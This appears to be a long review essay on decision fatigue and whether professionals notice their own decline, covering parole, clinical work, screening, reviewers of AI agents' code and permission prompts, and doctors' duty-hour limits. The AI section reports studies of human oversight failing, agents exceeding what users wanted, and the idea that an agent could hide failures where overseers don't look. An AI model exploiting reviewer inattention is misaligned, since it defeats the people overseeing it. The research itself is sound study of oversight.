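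This interpretation holds only if the cases were heard in roughly random order, and critics soon argued that they weren't. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. With this ordering, success rates would fall during each session even if the judges didn't tire, but the difference alone would not take the rates from 65% to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

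Glöckner also pointed out in 2016 that granting parole took longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. His simulations showed that such sensible planning could produce a good part of the drop. Decision fatigue may have played some role in those courtrooms, but the original study can't show how much.

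Large studies have also found little support for the theory behind the interpretation, ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited reserve, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested this on 2,141 people with a plan fixed in advance. Risely's *Decision fatigue* reports that the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.15. A later test in 36 laboratories found an effect almost as small. These results remove one of the main reasons to expect an effect from making decisions all day, but they don't rule it out, because the experiments used tasks lasting minutes.

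Field studies in medicine disagree. *Assessing decision fatigue in general practitioners' prescribing decisions* (Maier, 2024) found that family doctors prescribed more antibiotics and fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs as the day went on, with no convincing change for opioids or benzodiazepines. In a Swedish orthopaedic clinic, patients who saw a surgeon late in the shift were 33 percentage points less likely to be booked for an operation, according to Healthcare Economist's summary of a 2019 paper by Persson and colleagues.

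All of these changes could be signs of decision fatigue, but it is easy to decide after seeing the results which option took less effort. The explanation assumes that prescribing is the easier choice for antibiotics but the harder one for statins. That is plausible, since a patient with a cough may be asking for medicine and a patient with high cholesterol usually isn't. Patients who come at five o'clock may also differ from those who come at nine, which could explain some of the changes.

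Nurses on telephone helplines are a better test, because calls come in throughout the day and the nurse doesn't choose them. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses in Scotland. The odds that a nurse would take the cautious option, referring the caller to someone else the same day, rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson et al., 2025) then tested the idea on a far larger scale, using 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses in Sweden. Variation in the nurses' schedules made their tiredness close to random for some of the calls. Before the analysis, the researchers registered two predictions. Tired nurses should drift towards whichever judgement they personally made most often, and they should rate calls as more urgent. Neither happened,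 and in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Persson, who had earlier reported the large effect among surgeons, was one of the researchers.

This is the best test of decision fatigue at work, and it should count for more than the parole study. The Scottish result might reflect something particular to that helpline, such as how it scheduled breaks, or it might be a chance finding in a smaller sample. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain settings, could still exist. Even so, the number of decisions a reviewer has already made that day is, on its own, a poor reason for a manager to distrust the next one.

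### Why field effects might be small, or hidden

Professionals differ from laboratory volunteers in several ways that should protect them from the decline, including how much they practice. People who read breast screening mammograms in England, for example, must read at least 5,000 cases a year. In an experiment that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, trainee radiologists' accuracy at finding lumps in chest scans fell from 79% before a day's work to 75% after it, while qualified radiologists' accuracy didn't fall.

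The pace of work probably matters more. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader finishes, unlike the brief flashes in many laboratory tasks, so a short lapse need not cause a miss. The airport results fit this explanation, because hit rates fell when bags came too fast for a second look.

Readers in the mammography studies could also rest when they liked, and they knew that missing a cancer could lead to a death. That kind of motivation is hard to create in an experiment. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite evidence that radiologists behave differently in tests than in practice, so their accuracy in a test full of abnormal scans may be a poor guide to their accuracy in routine work.

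The effect in the records could also be small because the records are incomplete. Ivanovic and colleagues' hospital recorded about 2 errors per 1,000 scans (0.2%), while they cite published rates of major error in radiology of 2% to 6%. If those rates applied to their hospital, it discovered at most about one error in ten.

Even if checkers miss nine errors out of ten, comparing fresh and tired radiologists is still fair, though less precise, as long as checkers discover the same share of errors from both. The comparison can hide the effect of fatigue if tired radiologists make errors that are harder to discover. Suppose a fresh radiologist makes 20 errors per 1,000 scans, of which checkers discover 2, and a tired one makes 30. If the extra ten are faint abnormalities that the checkers also overlook, the records will show 2 errors for both radiologists.

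Breast screening has the best protection against this, because a missed cancer usually produces symptoms eventually. Planted weapons also solve the problem, because the software records where it put them. But about one in 45 of the images that Buser and colleagues' screeners saw contained a planted weapon, and the immediate feedback may have kept the screeners alert. People who review without planted errors may do worse over a long session than these screeners did.

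### Whether the professionals knew

None of these studies compared professionals' confidence in their decisions with their accuracy, so they don't show whether professionals notice when they get worse. The 2016 mammography trial didn't record how tired readers felt. Norwegian radiologists score every breast from 1 to 5 for how suspicious the image looks, but this score doesn't measure how confident they are in their judgment.

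Some experiments recorded feelings of fatigue alongside accuracy. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe one in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones before and after a day's work. Afterwards they felt more tired and reported more eye strain, and their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another, 12 radiologists scored 0.926 on a normal day and 0.806 after a night shift, when they also felt more tired. These results are group averages, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found no study in the series that directly tested whether the people who felt worst had also lost the most accuracy.

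The airport study comes closest to testing whether professionals act on what they notice. The screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate. They later said that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes. At ordinary workloads their hit rate hadn't fallen by then, which suggests that they noticed the effort before it affected their results.

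Under high workloads, however, the hit rate fell as sessions went on, so screeners who could sense the decline should have stopped sooner. They did not stop sooner in the 129 sessions that they ended for their own reasons. If anything, they worked slightly longer when it was busy, though the difference could easily be due to chance and only 15 screeners contributed data. They may not have noticed that they were missing more, or they may have noticed and stayed because there was a queue.

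## People reviewing AI output

An AI system's output usually looks finished, so a reviewer can accept it without redoing any of the work, whereas the radiologists and baggage screeners in the studies of long sessions had to search every image themselves. Researchers have begun to measure how people's review of AI output changes with experience, and how well people judge their own performance when they have AI help. Most of these studies measure only one of the two, and few last long enough for anyone to get very tired.

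### Approvals of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. The data cover 11,429 reviews over 207 days of 2025. Everyone made at least ten reviews, but half made 17 or fewer.

The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change. The researchers also sorted the reviews into tenths by how experienced the reviewer was at the time, and approvals again rose from the least experienced tenth to the most experienced.

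| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Inline comments per review without approval, if approvals had none | 1.40 | 1.37 |

Inline comments (remarks on particular lines of code) fell by 22%. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading.

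Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who keep seeing acceptable code inspect it less and begin to approve by reflex. They also consider whether reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason, or whether a growing backlog pushed them towards approval. The backlog explanation has little direct support, because slower reviews were not clearly more likely to end in approval.

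Their main evidence against justified trust is the comments. They expect reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. Instead, comments tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (correlation −0.56). But a sensible reviewer inspects less when faults become rarer, so fewer comments could also reflect justified trust.

Comments are also a doubtful measure of effort, because a reviewer who approves a change often has nothing to ask for. The last row of the table, calculated from the rows above it, assumes that approvals never came with inline comments. Reviews that didn't end in approval would then have averaged 1.40 comments at first and 1.37 at the end, so almost the whole drop would come from the larger share of approvals. Some approvals surely do come with comments, so this calculation overstates how much of the drop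 they explain. Still, the drop in comments adds much less to the evidence than it seems to.

In the same projects, approvals of human code fell from 37.8% of reviews in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Tiredness or a general slide into leniency should affect reviews of both kinds of code in the same way, so this difference counts against both explanations. It doesn't help distinguish habituation from justified trust, since either could apply to agents' code alone. The human code may also have changed. If experienced programmers began giving their routine changes to agents, difficult changes and newcomers' work would make up a larger share of the human code.

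Yu and colleagues report that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the date, which would suggest that the reviewers changed and the agents didn't. But each person's experience increases as time passes, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably. Among reviewers who worked with several agents, approval rates for Codex, Copilot and Devin each rose by between 9 and 10 percentage points. The reviewers may have changed, or all three agents may have improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

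Tiredness within a shift is unlikely to explain a change that developed over weeks or months, with nights of sleep in between. Habituation is more plausible, but 17 pull requests are not many to get used to, especially as each one is different. The 52 people who made 50 or more reviews would be a better test, but Yu and colleagues don't report their results separately. It would help most to know whether reviewers let through more bugs in their later approvals. That would mean they had become careless; otherwise, their extra trust was probably justified. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests they looked at, so they were not approving them automatically.

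### Permission prompts

People approve most of an agent's requests to run commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and Anthropic later put it at 97%. These rates don't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one command in 100 were dangerous.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

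Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness and habituation during the session could account for at most about 12 percentage points of the misses, because testers already missed about 83% early on, before the session could have tired them much. Many testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, and they also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs.

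Even those 12 points are uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve everything without reading get through more prompts in an hour, so they may have been more common among those who reached 50.

Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they became less sensitive (a lower d′) or more reluctant to reject anything (a higher criterion). If they rejected 3% of harmless commands early on, which is about the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject, their d′ would have started at about 0.9. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, and they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected only 0.5% by then, d′ would still be about 0.9 and only their criterion would have changed.

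Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

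Many users have stopped reviewing commands one at a time. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Some of these users may have realised that they weren't really reading the prompts. If so, they judged their own attention correctly, but responded by removing the check instead of taking a break or asking a colleague to look.

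### Estimated and measured speed

None of this shows how well reviewers thought they were doing. The best-known evidence on self-assessment in real work with AI concerns programmers' speed, not their accuracy as reviewers. It comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks in projects they knew well. For each of the 246 tasks, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

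Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. On average, a job that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 80.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated quite well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but the developers were wrong about how AI would affect those times. They kept fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A person can evidently be sceptical of an AI tool's individual suggestions and still be too optimistic about the tool overall.

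Developers may have misjudged how AI affected their speed partly because nobody did the same task twice. They knew how long a job took with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. But their estimates hardly changed between the start and end of the study, so they may mostly have been repeating what they already believed. Outside economists and machine-learning researchers also expected AI to save time, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

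METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error include no change (METR, 2026). METR considers these figures very weak evidence, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

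The original finding of a slowdown is therefore out of date, but the finding about self-assessment may still hold. If AI now saves these developers about a fifth of their time, what they believed in early 2025 has become true without any improvement in their ability to judge the time saved.

People's estimates have also grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier study, but this doesn't show that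 their estimates were more accurate. Similarly, in the survey of surgeons and pilots, what people had learned about fatigue probably shaped how they rated themselves.

### Overrating AI-assisted work

Accuracy is more relevant to a reviewer's job than speed. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem before answering. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right, and how many they and ChatGPT would each have got right alone.

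| | Estimated score out of 20 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| People without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (an earlier sample of 3,543 people) |

Participants overestimated their own scores by about 3.5 points and ChatGPT's by about 4. The second error could explain most of the first, because someone who thinks ChatGPT gets nearly 18 out of 20, and who mostly follows it, will expect to score not far below that. If so, participants misjudged the AI more than their own ability, and seeing its actual scores would correct their self-estimates better than rest would.

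AI didn't cause the whole overestimate. These people also expected to score about two points higher on their own than the earlier sample actually scored without AI, so they might well have been overconfident without ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because it involves two different groups of people. A later experiment by the same team included people who worked without AI, and Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the experiment had 452 participants and that overestimates of about four points persisted despite the better scores.

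As in the METR trial, people's estimates of their performance barely changed after they did the work. Participants expected to score 16.0 with ChatGPT before they started, and afterwards they thought they had scored 16.5. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. A company that picks its most AI-literate staff as reviewers shouldn't assume that they will know when they are doing badly.

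People don't always overestimate themselves in studies of AI assistance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI, and asked them to predict their scores on a final six-question test. All the groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But because the test was so short, many participants got every question right or every question wrong and had to be left out of this second comparison, which could therefore have missed a moderate effect.

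The contrast suggests that the effect of AI help on self-assessment varies, probably with the task and with whether people expect too much or too little of the AI.

### Confidence when the AI is wrong

A reviewer matters most when the AI is wrong. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which people answered seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer about half the time and a confident wrong answer otherwise. Those with access opened the chat on only about half of the problems.

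In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 46% of the problems right. Those with AI got 71% right when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. When they consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80% of the time. The wrong answers must therefore have led some people to miss problems they would have got right alone.

Access to AI raised people's overall confidence from 65% to 77%, but their accuracy across all the problems rose less, from 46% to roughly 51%. Their overconfidence therefore grew from about 20 points without AI to 26 with it.

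People also seemed not to notice how often the chatbot had misled them. Each additional wrong answer it gave should have lowered a person's expected score by almost 6 percentage points, but their confidence fell by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The tired reviewer in case A had the same problem, but these people had answered only seven questions and had no reason to be tired.

In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each answer. Their average confidence was practically the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, although their accuracy was 74% when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. But once Shaw and Nave controlled for whether the chatbot was right, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. If answers at 60% confidence had an even chance of being right, those at 90% would be right about 64% of the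 time. A team could therefore find more errors by rechecking the least confident answers than by rechecking at random, but it would still miss many of the errors that came from the AI.

Participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they earned a small bonus for each correct answer and found out straight away whether they were right. The half who got both rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. Their confidence didn't change reliably. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time, even though they had just seen the chatbot make mistakes.

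In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy on the problems with AI access from 52% to 39%. But when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Giving reviewers more time might therefore improve their work without reducing their over-trust.

Participants in these experiments asked for an answer to a trick question, while a professional reviewer's job is to look for faults, usually in a subject they know. The chatbot also made mistakes that people tend to make themselves, which are unusually hard to spot. Acceptance rates could be much lower among experienced reviewers.

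A fluent AI answer may also raise people's confidence by making a problem feel easy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this mechanism and reports small to moderate declines in self-monitoring among people who routinely leave work to AI. Sleep loss can lower confidence, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in a tired reviewer using a fluent AI assistant.

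### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems worsen each other until "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are poorly prepared to take over when it fails.

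According to Mitchell and colleagues, AI agents make this worse because they produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People have to pursue their own goals while following the agent's progress and judging whether each step is safe, so they take shortcuts. In a study the researchers cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests. Each shortcut gives people less practice at working things out, so they become less able to judge the next output and more dependent on shortcuts. The researchers add that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

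The position paper reviews existing research and contains no new data. Its central claim also combines tiredness, which builds up within a day, with loss of skill, which takes months or years. Evidence that reviewers get tired does not show that they lose skill, or vice versa.

Much of the evidence also comes from people who let AI do their work, not from people who check it. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, but this doesn't show that they would miss more faults in an essay. Checking can also be practice. Radiologists who read mammograms review images for their whole careers, and many become very good at it. They search each image themselves, though, and someone who only confirms an AI system's verdict gets much less practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who may lose the ability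 to notice what a contract has left out after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. This is plausible, but it is a thought experiment in an opinion article.

Some failures of oversight have nothing to do with the overseer's condition. Even a rested expert will miss an AI agent's errors if they can't see its actions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) concludes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in before a small mistake spreads.

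It is still unknown whether people who review AI output can tell when they are getting worse over a working day. A direct test would follow the same reviewers through whole shifts, measure how many known faults they catch and how confident they are, and compare them with people doing similar work without AI. None of the studies described here does this. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it tested each person once and reported nothing about their confidence. Fernandes and colleagues measured both accuracy and confidence, but participants spent only 42 minutes on average on the logic problems. Shaw and Nave also measured both, but used only seven reasoning problems.

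Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections, the first of which is that the effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and needs someone to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The difference from search engines is real, but their reply relies on self-reports and the essay study. Yu and colleagues' reviewers clearly adapted to agents over a few months, though nobody knows whether they adapted well.

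Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools such as clearer explanations and fuller logs would solve the problem, but they also want changes to how people work, including breaks and rotation. They point out that people rarely read explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale with every wrong answer, and most people who consulted it accepted the answer.

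The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that developers often train these systems on the approval of the same tired reviewers. They don't address a more modest version of the objection, in which software does most of the checking and people do a small share. That version is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's automated check caught more than six times as many of the planted commands as the testers did.

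However, the software is not good enough to work alone. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check let 17% through. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those reviewers would have far fewer requests to tire them or lead them to approve out of habit. But they would also get less practice, and they would be left with the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

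## Limits on duty hours and what they achieved

Employers can limit reviewers' hours if they can't rely on them to stop when tired. Hospitals, airlines and trucking companies already work under duty-hour limits, which cap how long a person may work or set how long they must rest. Nobody seems to have tested such limits on people who review AI output, but researchers have run several large trials with doctors. The results conflict, for reasons that matter to anyone who wants to copy the rules.

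The case for an outside limit has four premises:

1. Tired people make more errors.
2. They often don't notice how much worse they have become, or they notice and carry on.
3. A limit on hours makes people less tired.
4. When people are less tired, there are fewer errors overall, even counting any errors that the limit itself causes.

Plenty of evidence shows that tired people make more errors. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which people did much worse on many kinds of tests after less than 30 hours awake, though trainee doctors were affected somewhat less than others. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review in which the risk of an accident was twice as high after about 12 hours of work as after eight.

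The premise that tired people don't notice their impairment is weaker, because people who miss a whole night's sleep usually know they are doing worse. But a limit could also help people who know they are impaired and would otherwise keep working.

A shorter shift doesn't ensure that people use the extra time to sleep, and it also changes who does the work and how fast they have to do it.

### Rules for trainee doctors

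In the United States, a resident is a doctor training in a specialty, and an intern is a first-year resident. New York limited residents' hours after an inquiry into the 1984 death of Libby Zion, a patient treated by junior doctors. The body that accredits training programmes set national limits in 2003 and has changed them twice since.

| Year | Longest shift for interns | Longest shift for other residents |
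|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 24 hours, plus up to 6 for handover and teaching | The same |
| 2011 | 16 hours | 24 hours, plus up to 4 |
| 2017 | 24 hours, plus up to 4 | The same |

All three versions also cap the working week at 80 hours, averaged over four weeks.

Other countries are stricter. European law limits the working week to 48 hours. Since April 2024, Japan has limited most doctors to 960 hours of overtime a year, or roughly a 60-hour week, according to *Association between residents' work hours and patient care ownership*. On 3 November 2026, Spain's government approved a rule that limits residents' shifts to 17 hours, including the ordinary working day, and normally allows no more than four on-call shifts a month, according to Europa Press' *García destaca que nunca más un residente trabajará 24 horas seguidas* (2026). American residents can still work shifts 11 hours longer than the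 Spanish limit. The Spanish rule is too new to have produced any results.

### The 2004 trial in intensive care

The best evidence for limits comes from a trial in two ten-bed intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, randomly assigned interns to work a traditional schedule in one unit and a shorter one in the other. Three interns shared the traditional schedule, staying overnight every third night and sometimes working 34 hours at a stretch. Four interns shared the shorter schedule and worked at most about 16 hours at a stretch.

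Doctors followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in all, and noted anything that looked like an error. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule the intern was on, then classified each incident. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. (One patient in the unit for one day is a patient-day, and a serious error is one that harms the patient or easily could.)

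The largest difference was in diagnostic errors, such as misreading a test, which are the errors most like a reviewer's misses. There were 18.6 per 1,000 patient-days on one schedule and 3.3 on the other. These rates are based on only about 24 errors and three errors, so the true ratio could be much smaller. The rate of preventable harm to patients didn't differ significantly, but the trial was unlikely to detect even a 25% difference.

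All four premises are at least plausible here. On the shorter schedule, interns worked nearly 20 fewer hours a week, slept nearly an hour more a day and had fewer lapses of attention. But the hospital also added the fourth intern and had the outgoing and incoming interns overlap for an hour each evening to discuss every patient under a senior resident's supervision. Interns on both schedules used a new written template for handovers.

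Adding a fourth intern didn't increase total scheduled hours much. Three interns at 77 to 81 hours each were scheduled for 231 to 243 hours a week, and four at 60 to 63 hours each were scheduled for 240 to 252. The hospital needed a third more interns to provide roughly the same cover, and a rule on shift length doesn't provide the money to hire them.

### Two national trials

A few years after the 16-hour limit for interns took effect, two trials tested whether dropping it would harm patients. The first, known as FIRST, compared 118 surgical training programmes (Bilimoria, Chung and Hedges, 2016, *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training*). Half kept the 2011 rules, while the others could ignore the limits on shift length and time off between shifts as long as they kept to 80 hours a week. Death or a serious complication occurred in 9.0% of patients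 under the standard rules and 9.1% under the flexible ones.

The second trial, iCOMPARE, did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–2016 and measured how many older patients died within 30 days. The death rate fell slightly more in the standard programmes, which kept the limits (from 12.7% the year before to 12.2%), than in the flexible programmes (from 12.6% to 12.5%). The researchers had decided in advance that flexible rules would be acceptable if they could rule out a difference of more than one percentage point. They ruled out anything above 0.93 percentage points, which just met the test but still allows for nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients, a difference many people would consider large.

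The trial also recorded the sleep of 398 interns, who wore wrist monitors for two weeks (Basner, Asch and colleagues, 2019, *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine*). Those on flexible rules averaged 6.85 hours of sleep a day, about ten minutes less than the 7.03 hours averaged by those on standard rules. Some nights were much shorter. Emery, reporting on the trial for *Physician's Weekly*, gives 5.12 hours of sleep against 7.35 around the second day of a long overnight shift. According to Penn LDI's *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents' Sleep or Patient Safety*, the interns on flexible rules made up the lost sleep on their days off.

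Every morning the interns also rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 and took a short reaction-time test. The ratings were precise enough to rule out a meaningful difference between the groups, but the tests were not. Interns on flexible rules had slightly fewer lapses on average, but the data couldn't exclude as many as 1.6 more per test, which was above the researchers' limit of one. The tests therefore didn't show that these interns were more impaired than they felt, or that the two groups were equally alert. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a later review by Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), nevertheless summarises the results as showing equal alertness.

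iCOMPARE may mainly show that the limit did little to reduce average tiredness. If interns slept almost equally long under both sets of rules, death rates should be similar regardless of how tiredness affects accuracy. The trial provides hardly any evidence about how well an intern performs in the 26th hour of a shift.

Deaths are also an insensitive measure of interns' mistakes. In Boston, when interns worked the traditional schedule, colleagues caught about half of their serious errors before the errors reached the patient, and few of the rest would have been fatal. Interns could therefore make noticeably fewer errors without a detectable change in deaths.

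### More sleep and more errors

The next trial, ROSTERS, again counted errors. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, studied six paediatric intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with no shift longer than 16 hours, in random order. The researchers expected fewer errors on the shorter shifts.

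Residents made 79.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 97.1 on the short ones. The short-shift rate was 23% higher, or 53% higher after adjustment for differences between units and periods. With short shifts, errors rose by between 51% and 490% at three units, showed no clear change at two, and fell by 76% at one.

Tiredness can't easily explain the increase, because residents on the shorter shifts were better rested. They worked 62 hours a week instead of 68, slept about half an hour more a day, and did better on tests of attention. They slept less than four hours on 9% of days, down from 25%.

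However, each resident now had an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. The three units that got worse were those where residents had the most patients to begin with, and the one that improved was where they had the fewest.

A comparison with the 2004 trial supports the idea that something besides the residents' condition went wrong. The second row of this table shows all the serious errors that the researchers found in the units, minus those made by trainees.

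| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Boston, long shifts | Boston, short shifts | ROSTERS, long shifts | ROSTERS, short shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving the trainees | 136.0 | 100.1 | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Involving only other staff | 57.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 84.2 |

In Boston, only the interns' errors changed, as expected if rest was the cause. In ROSTERS, other people's errors rose by about 60%, although the researchers hadn't set out to change those people's schedules. Overstretched residents may have passed work and problems on to nurses and senior doctors. The staff who collected the data knew which schedule was in force and may also have looked harder during the months with short shifts, which would have inflated the residents' error count too.

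Landrigan and colleagues tried to estimate how short shifts would have affected errors if the number of patients per resident had stayed the same. Short shifts had 46% fewer errors when they treated that number as a continuous measure, 26% fewer when they sorted residents into four groups by workload, and 32% more when they used three groups. Because the direction of the effect depends on how workload is grouped, these estimates can't settle the question. Workload is still the most likely explanation, but mainly because of the pattern across the six units.

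### Handovers and compressed work

Shorter shifts can cause errors by increasing the number of handovers, and this could also happen in a review team. A doctor who leaves can pass on test results and instructions, but may forget to mention that a patient looked worse an hour ago than the numbers suggested, so the next doctor makes decisions knowing less about the patient.

*Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety* describes a study in which complications became more common after New York's early limits took effect, with no change in deaths. In another study, complications were more common when someone else was covering for the patient's usual resident. A tired doctor who knows the patient may sometimes be safer than a rested one who doesn't. But residents are often off duty at night, when hospitals have fewer staff, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

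Handovers probably don't explain the ROSTERS result, because they increased at all six units but only three got worse. They also increased in the 2004 trial, where errors fell. Hospitals can also reduce the harm from handovers. Starmer and colleagues (2014) trained residents at nine hospitals to hand over patients in a standard format, and medical errors fell by 23%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed.

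The other problem is compressed work, which means doing the same amount in less time. If a unit shortens shifts without adding people, each doctor on duty has more patients. In ROSTERS, the shorter week and slightly fuller units alone would have raised the number of patients per resident from 6.7 to about 7.9. The number actually rose to 8.8, so the way the units arranged their staff must have added to the load. Hospitals that limit hours can therefore still choose how much compression to accept.

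Time pressure can also cancel the benefit of rest. A resident who has slept well but has no time to reread a chart may miss the same thing as a tired resident who reads it twice. The records would show that the limit on duty hours had failed, but not the reason.

### Evidence from outside the trials

Studies of ordinary practice give much more support to limits on duty hours. Weaver, Landrigan and colleagues (2022), in *National improvements in resident physician-reported patient safety*, surveyed 14,796 residents, some before the 16-hour limit for interns and some while it was in force. Under the limit, residents were 32% less likely to report a significant medical error and 63% less likely to report an error that led to a patient's death.

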